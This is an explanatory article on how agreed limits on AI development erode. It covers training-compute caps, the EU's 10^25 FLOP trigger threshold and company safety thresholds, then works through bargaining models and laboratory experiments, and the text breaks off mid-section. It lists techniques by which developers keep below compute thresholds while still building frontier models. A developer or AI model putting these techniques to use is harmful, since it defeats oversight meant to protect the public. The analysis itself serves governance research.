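# How agreed limits on AI compute and safety thresholds are loosened by later renegotiation

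## What the limits are and what counts as eroding them

Since 2023, governments, AI companies and researchers have drawn up limits on the development of advanced AI. Some limits are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. A law may attach duties to any model trained with more than a given amount, and several proposed treaties would forbid training beyond a given amount. Other limits are based on what a model can do, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, and a company promises to add safeguards or stop when one of its models reaches such a limit.

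All of these can change after people agree on them. AI is developing quickly and its risks are poorly understood, so some changes will be improvements. But a more powerful party can reopen a limit because it no longer wants to keep it, and the first concession may become the starting point for the next demand. Bargaining theory, laboratory experiments, the history of other agreements and the short record of AI all bear on whether AI limits loosen in this way and what might prevent it.

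### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Rules on AI hardware sometimes use FLOP per second, which measures speed rather than a total amount.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe two ways of arriving at the figure. One starts from the hardware: multiply the number of chips, their peak speed, the length of the training run and the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, typically 20% to 60%. The other starts from the model and uses the formula

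C = 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) active at each step, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it, which gives the six. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the formula yields 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a more detailed count yields 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%. The hardware method and the formula usually agree, and differ by a factor of two at most.

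Regulators like the measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins and outsiders can check it without seeing the model's design. It also tracks capability, though imperfectly. Erben and colleagues warn that the link has weakened as developers put more work into the later stages of training and have models do more computation when in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year, and the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP.

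### Three kinds of limit, and who agrees to them

Writers on AI policy use the word "threshold" for three rather different things.

A compute cap is an amount of training compute or chips that no one may exceed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. No such agreement is in force. The parties would be states, and each would have to bind the developers on its territory.

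A trigger threshold is an amount of compute above which legal duties apply but nothing is banned. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider may still build and sell it, but takes on duties that include evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists that threshold as in force and its American counterpart, a reporting rule at 10^26 FLOP in Executive Order 14110, as revoked. Lawmakers or officials set trigger thresholds and do not need developers' consent, though developers can lobby them. Any bargaining between the two sides therefore takes place outside the rule itself.

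A safety threshold is a level of dangerous capability or risk at which a developer has said it will add safeguards, hold back a model or stop. OpenAI's policy, for example, is not to deploy a model that reaches "High" capability in an area such as biological weapons until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risk. Companies publish these thresholds in documents called safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' frameworks as of December 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds, eight contained conditions for halting development, and all twelve included provisions for updates.

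A company can rewrite a rule it imposed on itself without renegotiating with anyone. Governments have begun to act as something like a counterparty. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. Under both, developers still choose their own thresholds. A company that relaxes its own policy may harm safety as much as a state that forces others to renegotiate a treaty, but the explanation would have to be different, such as competition or a change of mind, because the company had no weaker partner to extract concessions from.

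### Renegotiation, revision, breach and withdrawal

News reports tend to describe any loosening as a limit being "dropped" or "weakened". At least four separate events can lie behind the word.

In a renegotiation, the parties change their agreement by common consent, even if one consents reluctantly because the alternative is worse. In a unilateral revision, whoever has the authority to set the limit changes it without needing anyone else's consent, as when a company edits its framework or a parliament amends a statute. In a breach, a party exceeds the limit while still bound by it. In a withdrawal, a party ends its own obligation, whether or not the others carry on without it.

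For treaties, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out when a state may leave, and Finke (2026) goes through the relevant articles in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. A state may leave on the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties consent (Article 54). If the treaty has no exit clause, a state may not withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to (Article 56). A state may invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if nobody foresaw the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change radically transforms what remains to be done (Article 62). Finke finds it hard to foresee what would meet that last test for an AI agreement, but suggests one likely scenario, in which a state outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI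 than the members. Even with these rules, whether a state has legitimately left can be disputed, as with North Korea, which says it has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty although the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

Two further cases sit close to these four. An agreement may contain what Finke calls a relaxation condition, a condition on which its limit goes up. If the condition comes true and the limit rises, the parties have carried out their agreement and reopened nothing. A developer can also stay within the letter of a limit and defeat its purpose. *Beyond Training* cites Pistillo and Villalobos for four techniques that produce a frontier model while keeping below a training-compute threshold:

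- fine-tuning a smaller model that already exists
- reusing components of earlier models
- expanding an existing model
- spending unusually large amounts of compute when the model is in use

An agreed limit can be loosened without being breached, so the rules for counting compute matter as much as the number. For example, changing what counts as training can loosen a limit of 10^25 FLOP without changing the figure.

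### Passive erosion

A limit can also weaken without anyone changing it. Researchers keep finding better algorithms and better training data, so developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article by Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI, explains the standard way to express this as "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a cap stands at C and efficiency improves by a factor of g every year, then t years after the parties sign, a developer at the cap has effective compute of C × g^t, measured against the methods of the year they signed.

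Suppose the cap is 10^25 FLOP. If efficiency improves 3× a year, then after two years a developer who obeys the cap can build a model that would have taken 9 × 10^25 FLOP when the agreement was signed. At 6× a year, the figure is 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The number of chips needed for a given model also falls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needs 10,000 H100s (a leading Nvidia chip) in 2022 and, at 3× a year, only about 1,000 in 2024.

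A cap still slows progress, because developers under it gain only from efficiency, while uncapped developers would also gain from larger runs. If compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute would grow 225-fold in two years without the cap and ninefold with it. Because the cap doesn't stop progress entirely, Scher and colleagues would also restrict some AI research.

The size of g is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives roughly 2× to 6× a year, based on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) relates models' capability scores to their training compute and release dates. Its central estimate is 6×, with results from 1× to 50× across three model families. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6× when data and model size stay fixed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*,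 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks the model that reaches each capability level with the least compute, and finds that the compute needed halves every two months. Ho's best guess is 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, and the error bars of the estimates he collected run from 1.1× to 300×. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in late October 2026, still finds estimates an order of magnitude apart.

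| Efficiency gain per year | Source of the estimate | Worth of a fixed 10^25 FLOP cap after two years | Cap that would hold capability constant after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Gundlach | 2.6 times as much | 3.9 × 10^24 |
| 3× | 2024 study, as used in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 9 times | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 36 times | 2.8 × 10^23 |
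| 10× | Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | 100 times | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| 60× | MIRI | 3,600 times | 2.8 × 10^21 |

The figures differ partly because the data are poor. Developers often do not disclose their training compute, and benchmarks saturate too quickly to support a long trend. The figures also measure different things. Gundlach's leaves out gains from better data, while MIRI's counts every low-compute imitation of an older model.

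Past rates of algorithmic progress may also overstate how fast algorithms would improve under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the biggest improvements raise efficiency more in larger training runs. Ho cites its comparison of the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Developers kept at one scale by a cap would miss the gains that come only with larger runs. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extends its conclusions to 10^23, which Ho calls a heroic extrapolation.

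Better data may not depend on scale in the same way, and distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one, does not obviously need a growing budget. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the training compute. If a cap sits below the size of existing models, distillation could quickly bring capped models up to the level of their teachers, though not beyond it. Anyone drafting a cap today would be rash to plan for efficiency to less than double each year, the bottom of Ho's interval, and even at that rate the same cap would allow four times as much effective compute after two years.

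The rate may not stay constant either. Tadepalli models what happens as AI systems do more and more of the research, and in 49% of his simulations progress accelerates without any new chips. But his model leaves out training compute as a bottleneck, which a cap would make it.

### Which way a limit should move

To hold capability constant, a cap has to fall as fast as efficiency rises, as in the last column of the table. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) likewise concludes that any threshold that prohibits training must be lowered once developers can build a dangerous model below it. He adds that lowering it works only for so long, because a dangerous model might eventually need only a single consumer graphics card. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that efficiency sets only an upper bound on how fast a limit needs to fall, since risk is what ultimately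 matters and a society with better defenses can tolerate more capable models.

Under passive erosion, a party that wants a looser cap only has to refuse to talk, while a party that wants to preserve the original bargain must ask for a change. So a request to reopen a limit does not show which party is eroding it.

Trigger thresholds are often also meant to pick out the few most advanced models for scrutiny. As compute budgets grow, ordinary models cross the line too. Erben and colleagues' projections for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP, at dates between August 2025 and August 2026, range from 25 to 2,007. They recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26, reviewing it twice a year and aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If the purpose were instead to cover every model of a given capability, the threshold would have to fall, which would bring in start-ups and university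 groups. After two years of 3× annual gains, a rise to 10^26 would be a 90-fold loosening of a threshold meant to track capability, but might not loosen one meant to pick out the most advanced models.

An agreed limit is eroded, then, when it is loosened in effect and new evidence about the risk does not justify the change. Such evidence can justify either tightening or loosening a limit. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that controls on AI hardware and training can become too strict or too loose, and advises regulators to review them at least once a year. Repeated evaluations that find little danger in the models above a threshold would be a good reason to raise it.

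Proposals to raise a threshold tend to combine claims about risk with claims about the regulator's capacity. Erben and colleagues' case for 10^26 rests partly on the claim that older models above the current threshold probably pose no systemic risk, which others can test, and partly on how many models a regulator has the staff to assess. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that a regulator accepts a higher level of risk to society when it raises a threshold because cheaper hardware has brought too many developers within its scope. Raising the threshold for that reason may be a sensible use of a small staff, but it still erodes the limit if the old threshold was meant to cover those developers' models.

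### Five questions for judging a case

The rest of the evidence concerns one kind of erosion, the repeated-demand pattern, in which a stronger party obtains one concession and then uses its position to ask for more. Five questions distinguish this pattern from similar ones.

1. Was there an agreed limit between two parties? A company's own policy fails at this point unless a contract, a law or a promise to someone else stands behind it.
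2. Was one of them stronger? Size is a poor guide. What counts is the disagreement outcome, meaning what each party gets if the talks fail: a small supplier with many other customers can be stronger than a large buyer with no other source.
3. Had the other already conceded something? If not, the demand is an opening bid, and there is no earlier gain for the stronger party to build on.
4. Did the demands continue or grow? One loosening followed by years of quiet does not fit.
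5. Did the case for change rest on leverage or on new evidence about risk? A threat to walk out is leverage. A set of test results that the other side can check is evidence.

A case fits the pattern when the answers to the first four questions are yes and the answer to the fifth is leverage. If the fifth answer is good evidence instead, the same events are a series of justified revisions, and a well-managed agreement on a fast-moving technology could look like that from outside.

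The fifth question therefore decides most hard cases, and its answer is also the easiest to fake. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work towards meeting a condition for relaxing a limit, whatever the condition was meant to achieve, and he expects others to spend resources on keeping an agreement in place after AI development has become safe. It helps to check whether evidence that outsiders could examine existed before the demand to loosen the limit, and whether the party relying on that evidence would have accepted a tighter limit if the results had gone the other way.

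## Bargaining theory: when one concession leads to the next demand

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on threats and diplomacy, the economist Thomas Schelling explains salami tactics with a child whose parents tell him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his bare feet in. If nobody objects, he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water. He wades about without going deeper, then goes a little deeper, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

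Salami tactics work because most commitments have vague limits. A party can test a commitment with a small trespass, call it a mistake if the other side resists, and treat it as a precedent if the other side lets it pass. Where there is no clear line between minor and major offences, the trespass can grow without any single step clearly requiring a response. Schelling adds that these tactics sometimes fail. The United States eventually reacted to the Soviet buildup in Cuba, though only after a long time, and parties are less tempted to exploit loopholes when the defender is known to react unreasonably on occasion.

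A limit in FLOP is fairly precise, though the rules for counting training compute leave some room to edge past it. But the parties can also change the number itself, and Schelling (1956) explains in *An Essay on Bargaining* why a number is hard to keep fixed. Suppose two governments would each accept any compute cap between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP rather than have no agreement. Wherever they settle, at least one of them would have accepted a worse figure, and the other knows it, so "there is no resting place," as Schelling writes.

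Thomas Schelling argued that people defend principles more convincingly than quantities. A union can hardly stake its reputation on a wage of exactly $2.07½ an hour, but it can stake it on a cost-of-living formula that happens to produce $2.07½. Round numbers are somewhat easier to defend than other quantities. AI limits have mostly been set at powers of ten, which may help a little, because moving to the next power of ten would loosen the limit tenfold, and that is hard to present as a minor change.

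Schelling's puzzle would arise even if the two sides' relative strength never changed. But one concession leads to the next demand only if it improves the demander's position.

### Fearon's model

The political scientist James Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, builds a model in which it does. Two states divide a territory again and again, and land makes its holder stronger. Four quantities describe the situation:

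- x is the share the demander holds, from 0 to 1.
- p(x) is the demander's chance of winning a conflict when it holds that share.
- c is the cost of a conflict to the conceding side, in units where holding everything for one round is worth 1.
- d is the discount factor, or how much the next round counts compared with this one.

In each round the demander announces a new division, and the other side either accepts it or fights. The winner of a conflict takes everything for good. The demander's odds of winning depend on the share it held before its latest demand, because it has had no time to use what it just took. If the other side accepts, the demander starts the next round with a larger share and better odds.

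The conceding side therefore compares fighting now with accepting the demand. Fighting now is worth (1 − p(x_old)) / (1 − d) − c, which is its chance of winning times the value of holding everything forever, minus its losses from fighting. Accepting gives it 1 − x_new in this round, but it then faces another demand in the next. The demander will again push until yielding and fighting are equally good for the conceding side, so the conceding side's future after accepting is worth what it would get by fighting next round, from a weaker position.

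The demander asks for the share that makes the two amounts equal. For a risk-neutral conceding side, one that values a gamble at its average payoff, the condition reduces to

p(x_old) + c(1 − d)² = (1 − d) × x_new + d × p(x_new)

The left side is the demander's present strength plus a small extra amount it can demand because the other side wants to avoid a conflict. The right side is a weighted average of the share the demander asks for and the strength that share will give it. When d is high, most of the weight is on future strength.

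### Three worked cases

In one example, d = 0.9, c = 0.5 and the initial split is even. Holding everything forever is then worth 10, so the conceding side's loss from a conflict, c, is 5% of that. The premium c(1 − d)² is 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005. What happens next depends on how steeply strength rises with the share held.

In the proportional case, p(x) = x, the right side of the condition becomes 0.1x_new + 0.9x_new = x_new, so each demand adds 0.005 to the demander's share. In the first round, fighting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5 to the conceding side. If it accepts a demand for 0.505, it keeps 0.495 this round and faces a future worth 4.45, or 0.9 × 4.45 = 4.005 today, for the same total of 4.5. Each later round repeats this with the conceding side slightly worse off. The demands never stop at an intermediate share, and after 100 rounds the demander has everything.

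**In the flat case, p(x) = 0.25 + 0.5x**, so a larger share adds only half as much strength. The condition gives x_new = (0.03 + 0.5x_old) / 0.55, so the demander moves from 0.5 to 0.509, then 0.517, then 0.525. Each round closes one eleventh of the remaining distance to 0.6. At 0.6 the conceding side still has a 45% chance of winning, which makes fighting worth 4.0, exactly what it gets by keeping its 0.4 forever. It would refuse to give up any more, because its share has shrunk faster than its strength and this has made it more willing to fight. A demander that began above 0.6 would have to give some back.

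**Steep, p(x) = 2x − 0.5.** A larger share now adds twice as much strength, and the demander is certain to win once its share reaches 0.75. The condition gives x_new = (2x_old − 0.045) / 1.9. The first step is only 0.0026, but each is about 5% bigger than the one before. The demander passes 0.75 in round 35 and takes everything in round 36. This case also has a balancing point, at 0.45, but it is unstable. If the demander had started just below 0.45, it would have had to make the concessions, and they would have grown.

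| After round | Flat | Proportional | Steep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.509 | 0.505 | 0.503 |
| 10 | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.534 |
| 20 | 0.585 | 0.600 | 0.589 |
| 30 | 0.594 | 0.650 | 0.683 |
| 36 | 0.597 | 0.680 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Judging the three cases by their first ten rounds would put them in the wrong order. The conceding side resists hardest in the steep case because it can see how much each slice will weaken it, so the demander has to begin with very small slices.

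Fearon compares this with a case where strength is fixed at one half. There, the demander would ask for 0.55 in the first round and never ask again. When strength depends on the share, as in the proportional case, it first asks for 0.505 and needs ten rounds to reach 0.55. The conceding side gives up much less at a time because it foresees further demands, but it still gives in because no single demand is worth a conflict. Each concession is larger when conflict would be more damaging, and smaller when the conceding side is more patient. At d = 0.99, the demander in the proportional case gains only 0.00005 a round.

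### Who is allowed to change the division

In these examples, the demander can impose a new division that the other side must accept or fight. Fearon shows that much of the result holds without this advantage, under any procedure that lets either side fight instead of accepting, as long as the shares keep moving in one direction. If a larger share adds little enough strength, the two sides end up roughly balanced unless the starting division is very unequal. If it adds enough strength, any sufficiently unequal start ends with the weaker side losing everything or nearly everything.

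In the proportional case, by contrast, neither side would ever rather fight than keep its present share forever, so the outcome depends on who gets to make the offers. In a footnote, Fearon conjectures that if both sides must agree to any change, a division will last as long as neither side would rather fight than live with it. He doesn't prove this, but if he is right, a rule of mutual consent would preserve an even split in all three worked cases when conflict lowers both sides' payoffs by 0.5, because neither side would fight over it. In the steep case, this holds only up to 0.55. Above that, the demander would do better by fighting than by keeping what it has, so the other side's veto offers little protection.

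A treaty can give every party a veto over raising a compute cap, but the veto only applies to changes to the text. A government can still start a training run above the cap and dare the others to respond. Passive erosion also avoids the veto because it requires no amendment.

### Sudden shifts in power

In Fearon's basic model, the two sides never fight, but this result depends on small concessions producing small changes in strength. If one more small concession would let the demander cross a river, for example, and greatly improve its odds of winning, the other side may prefer to fight now rather than concede anything. Both would be better off if the demander could promise not to exploit its new position, but it can't make that promise credible, which is known as the commitment problem.

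Powell's 2006 article *War as a Commitment Problem* finds that bargaining fails when the shift in power from one round to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, the amount the two sides together save by not fighting. If a conflict would destroy a fifth of everything at stake and both sides are patient, the shift has to exceed 0.2 / 0.8, or 25 percentage points in the chance of winning. The same condition covers a declining state that attacks a rising one, a state that strikes first because doing so gives it an advantage, and a state that refuses to hand over a source of strength.

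Powell also corrects Fearon's claim that even a small jump in power can cause war between patient states. Fearon treats the damage from war as a one-time loss, which is trivial compared with an endless future. If war instead destroys a fixed fraction of the stakes, only a large jump can cause it. Researchers have since tested commitment problems in laboratory experiments, and Gan has built a model of an AI pause.

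This suggests that a party asked to accept a slightly looser cap on AI will tend to agree. But if it expects the next increase to give its rival a decisive capability, it has reason to refuse even if the agreement collapses. A record without gradual loosening might therefore mean that the limit was robust, or that the parties abandoned the agreement before any loosening began.

Powell describes a separate route to breakdown that does not depend on jumps. When a state must spend on arms every year to deter an attack, it may decide that one attempt to remove the threat is cheaper than deterring it forever. A permanent compute cap would also cost money every year, for inspections and for keeping a response ready, and a party tired of paying could reach a similar conclusion.

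### What a concession on AI adds to bargaining power

One concession leads to further demands when the thing conceded adds enough to the demander's strength. Fearon had territory in mind, but he suggests that firms dividing a market under the threat of a price war could face the same problem if a larger market share makes a firm better at fighting one.

Compute plausibly has this property. Its owner can train better models, sell access to them, buy more chips with the proceeds, and use the models for work on weapons, hacking or further AI research. If an agreement collapsed, the party with more chips already running would start ahead, so each increase a party obtains improves its disagreement outcome.

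It is much harder to say whether the relation is steep enough for each concession to lead to another demand, and nobody has measured p(x) for AI. If AI systems speed up AI research, as they do in Tadepalli's simulations, a small early lead could grow into a large one, which suggests the relation is steep. Distillation suggests the opposite, since extra compute gives only a short lead if followers can imitate the result cheaply.

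In Fearon's model, one side's gain is the other's loss, but a higher cap normally applies to everyone. If two countries have equal stocks of chips and the cap rises tenfold for both, x stays at one half. The change favours one side only if that side can use more of the added allowance, because it has more chips, more electricity or better engineers. A request for a higher common cap therefore fits the model best when it comes from the party with idle capacity. The model applies directly to an exemption for one country or a larger national quota of chips.

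A looser safety threshold adds to bargaining power less directly. A developer allowed to release a model with fewer safeguards can sell it sooner, and the revenue may eventually pay for chips, staff and lobbyists. Much of the gain can be lost before then, particularly if competitors loosen their thresholds too. Thresholds would therefore probably loosen somewhat and then stay where they are.

But a concession can encourage further demands without making the other side any stronger. Schelling points out that conceding moves a party closer to its opponent's position and changes the opponent's estimate of how firm that party is. It may also show that an earlier "final" position was never final. A regulator that drops a safety threshold under pressure may be just as powerful the next day and still face another request, because the company has learned that the regulator may yield. Fearon's model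 leaves out this effect because both sides know everything about each other from the start. The two mechanisms need different remedies. A party worried about its reputation can concede on a stated principle that excludes the next request, but that principle doesn't remove the strength the other side has gained from chips it has already installed.

### Changing the facts first

The demander in Fearon's model in effect grabs land and waits to see what happens. Maass (2021) focuses on this behaviour in *Salami Tactics*. He defines the term as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis (changes made without the rival's consent) to gain influence without provoking major retaliation. He cites Dan Altman's finding that since the First World War states have been about nine times as likely to gain territory by fait accompli as by coercive threat.

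Maass's own model differs from Fearon's in two useful ways. The rival is unsure how much more the other side wants, and it can retaliate by means short of war, such as sanctions. From the model he derives five conditions under which salami tactics are most attractive:

1. Retaliation would be costly for the rival.
2. The rival is unlikely to be able to reverse the change.
3. The change costs little to make.
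4. The rival has little fear of further encroachment.
5. The state itself expects further gains.

Maass illustrates these conditions with the American annexation of Florida in the 1810s and Russia's interventions in Georgia and Ukraine, which are all about territory. Several would also apply to a compute agreement. Training a model is hard to reverse, because its owner can copy the finished model, and destroying the data centre where it was trained doesn't remove the copies. Retaliation could be expensive for a country that depends on the violator's chips or cloud services. Cost favours the violator less, since large training runs are expensive, though a run just over the cap costs only slightly more than one just under it.

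The last two conditions are in tension, because the demander does best when it privately expects further gains but its rival believes it will stop. Maass therefore expects such states to describe their aims as limited and legitimate, or to blame private citizens acting on their own. Statements that a change to an AI limit is a one-off adjustment are similarly weak evidence, because states that intend to stop and states that intend to demand more both have reason to make them. But the more often the demander acts, the less plausible its reassurances become and the more willing its rival is to bear the costs of retaliation.

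### Hold-up

Hold-up, a problem studied in contract economics, is closely related to the commitment problem. It occurs when one party makes an investment that is worth much more inside a particular relationship than outside it. Once that party has spent the money, its partner can reopen the terms.

Suppose a supplier must spend 60 to adapt its product to one customer. The adapted product is worth 100 to that customer and 10 to anyone else. Before spending anything, the supplier can insist on a price above 60 or refuse the deal at no loss. Once it has spent the money, its only alternative is to sell to someone else for 10. If the two then renegotiate the price and split the gain from trading equally, the supplier gets 10 plus half of 90, which is 55. It loses 5 on a project worth 40 to the two of them together, so a supplier that expects this will not invest.

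Like the concession in Fearon's model, the investment leaves one party worse off if the two sides fail to agree. The other party can then demand more without having grown stronger in any general sense. A small company that has built its product around one developer's model can be held up in this way. So can a developer that has designed its training software for one cloud provider's chips, and the developer may be the weaker side even if it is a famous AI company. A state that closes data centres to comply with a treaty has also made an investment it can't quickly reverse, because rebuilding takes time while others race ahead.

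Hold-up also ends once the partner has taken what the sunk investment exposes, unless the weaker party invests again. Simple hold-up would therefore produce a single harsh renegotiation followed by no further demands, which would not qualify as the repeated-demand pattern under the fourth of the five questions. But when a relationship requires new investment every year, as computing contracts often do, each investment can create another opportunity for hold-up.

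### Demanders who want only so much

The demander in Fearon's model always wants more. Kenneth Schultz and Henk Goemans object that real states rarely behave this way in territorial disputes. States usually claim a particular area, often a small one, with boundaries that come from history or geography and do not expand whenever the claimant gets stronger.

In the proportional case of the worked example, if everyone knows that the demander wants 0.55 and no more, the conceding side can accept giving up 0.55 at once, because the 0.45 it keeps forever is worth 4.5, the same as fighting. A demander with a known limit therefore gets in one round what an insatiable one needs ten rounds to reach, and then it stops. A large early concession can be a sign that the conceding side trusts the demander, and refusing such a demander for fear of further demands would risk a conflict needlessly.

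A state making concessions may struggle to know which kind of demander it faces. Powell discusses British policy towards Germany in the 1930s, when officials were unsure whether Hitler's aims ended with Austria and the German-speaking parts of Czechoslovakia. Britain and France made growing concessions that they hoped would satisfy him. Powell argues that Britain went to war as it became more confident that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy, so uncertainty alone does not explain the war. The concessions had helped Britain learn about Hitler's aims, but they had also strengthened Germany.

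Some demands for looser AI rules are naturally limited. A hospital consortium that wants an exemption for a medical model has little use for a second exemption to build a military one. It is harder to tell whether a frontier developer's demands are limited, because the amount of compute it wants depends on how much its competitors have, and they are growing too. It may want a limited amount at any given time but still want more each year.

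### Bargaining over the source of power

If the weaker side fears a future shift in power, the parties could negotiate over the shift itself. Chadefaux (2011) formalizes this idea in *Bargaining over power*, starting with a two-round game in which a rising state cannot promise restraint. With d = 0.9, c = 0.5 and a rising state that has a 30% chance of winning today, his condition implies that the declining state will fight if that chance will rise above about 69% in the next round.

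Chadefaux then lets the two sides also bargain over the resources that determine who would win a war. With this change, war never occurs in the model, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. The rising state can give up some of its future strength now, so the other side doesn't have to trust it later. Chadefaux gives demilitarised zones and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as real examples. Another is the French order of 30 July 1914 to pull troops back ten kilometres from the German border, though war still began within days.

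A cap on compute is an agreement of this kind because it directly limits a source of power. Parties could also pair any increase in the cap with an offsetting transfer, such as putting more chips under joint control. The reply weakens Fearon's conclusion most where the source of power is easy to see and hand over.

Chadefaux lists several things that can make such bargains not worth making, including third parties, domestic politics and problems of fungibility. He also shows that Fearon's peaceful result can fail when one side values the future more than the other does, which seems likely between a government facing an election and one that isn't, or between a regulator and a company short of cash. Chadefaux's basic model also separates power from benefits, so a state can give up cannons and keep its land. But a data centre provides both, because the chips that train a dangerous model also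 run ordinary commercial services. A country asked to give up bargaining power would therefore also have to give up income.

### When giving way is sensible

Conceding is often the right choice for the side that does it. Fearon calls appeasement optimal for the conceding state, provided that the demander asks for no more than the condition allows. In the proportional case, the conceding side can do no better than 4.5 at the start, whether it fights or concedes at every step. The demander does better without a fight, so conceding avoids waste. A series of concessions therefore doesn't prove that the weaker party lacked will or judged its position badly.

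This reply is sound for the two parties, but the models leave out everyone else. When a buyer and a seller renegotiate a price, their own gains and losses are most of what matters. A limit on dangerous AI, however, exists largely to protect people who take no part in the negotiation. A company may be right to accept weaker safeguards to keep a large customer, and a government may be right to accept a higher cap to preserve a treaty, while the added risk falls on the public. A bargain can therefore be efficient in Fearon's sense and still erode the limit.

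The models also hold the facts constant. In them, no later test result can show that a threshold was too strict, so every change in x comes from leverage. An analyst who forgot this when applying the models to real negotiations would see even a justified revision as extraction.

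## Laboratory experiments on repeated demands and renegotiation

Fearon's and Powell's models assume that the weaker party works out what it will later lose by making a concession, and refuses if the loss is too great. Psychologists have proposed reasons why one concession might lead to another that involve less calculation. For example, people may want to act consistently with what they have already agreed to, or may fail to notice a change that comes in small steps. Researchers have tested both kinds of explanation in experiments, mostly with students and small sums of money.

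### Refusing a deal because of the next one

In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley had pairs of students divide a resource worth one dollar a round. Player A proposed a split, and player B accepted or rejected it. A rejection triggered a lottery that stood in for war. Each player paid 20 cents, and the winner took the whole resource in that round and every later one. A had a 30% chance of winning the lottery in the first round and 70% from the second round on. After each round, the computer decided at random whether the pair continued. Half the students played with a 30% chance of continuing, and half with a 70% chance.

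B faces the commitment problem because A cannot promise to stay generous once it is strong. If the game is likely to continue, no first offer can make up for this. At a 70% chance of continuing, a game lasts 3.33 rounds on average, so fighting immediately is worth 0.7 × 3.33 − 0.2 = 2.13 to B. If A instead offered the entire dollar in the first round, B would get 1 now and a 70% chance of reaching a second round in which its position is worth only 0.8. That totals 1.56, so B should refuse even this offer. At a 30% chance of continuing, the future matters much less, and B should accept any offer of about 73 cents or more.

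Seventy-two students took part, 36 in each version. Each student played eleven different opponents, then played them all again. The table shows the share of first-round offers that B rejected.

| First-round offers | 70% chance of continuing | 30% chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, both times through | 58% | 53% |
| All offers, second time through | 63% | 51% |
| Offers of 70 cents or more, both times through | 53% | 31% |
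| Offers of 70 cents or more, second time through | 61% | 35% |

The students' rejections differed between the two versions of the game in the direction the theory predicts, but by much less. After gaining experience, they rejected generous offers 26 percentage points more often when the game was likely to continue. The theory predicts that they would reject all such offers in that version and almost none in the other. Across offers of all sizes, the gap was 12 points, which is weak evidence of a difference (p = 0.08, one-sided test). The first time they played, there was no such gap.

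Tingley attributes the change to learning. He also ran the 70% version with students taking a game theory course, and those who had already heard a lecture on repeated games rejected first offers 9 percentage points more often than those who hadn't. But the 95% interval runs from 5 points less often to 25 more often, so this result adds little support for his explanation.

Both versions contained the same shift in power, so the experiment compares long games with short ones and can't show what would have happened without a shift. Kai Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017) separates the commitment problem from private information, the other standard explanation for failed bargaining. It finds more conflict when players face a commitment problem. The two studies suggest that people sometimes reject a deal because they expect a worse one later.

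In Tingley's game, though, A grows stronger on schedule whatever B gives away, whereas in Fearon's model the concession itself makes the demander stronger. The experiment therefore better fits a country that expects its rival to overtake it in AI anyway than one that strengthens its rival by granting it a larger quota of chips. A country that expects to be overtaken might accept a compute cap for two years but refuse the same cap for twenty, although diplomats usually hope that a long relationship will make cooperation easier.

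### Small requests followed by large ones

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser (1966) named the foot-in-the-door technique in *Compliance Without Pressure*. Their first experiment involved 156 women in Palo Alto, California. A caller asked some of them a few questions about the soap they used at home. Three days later he asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in the house listing everything in the cupboards. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who had received no earlier call.

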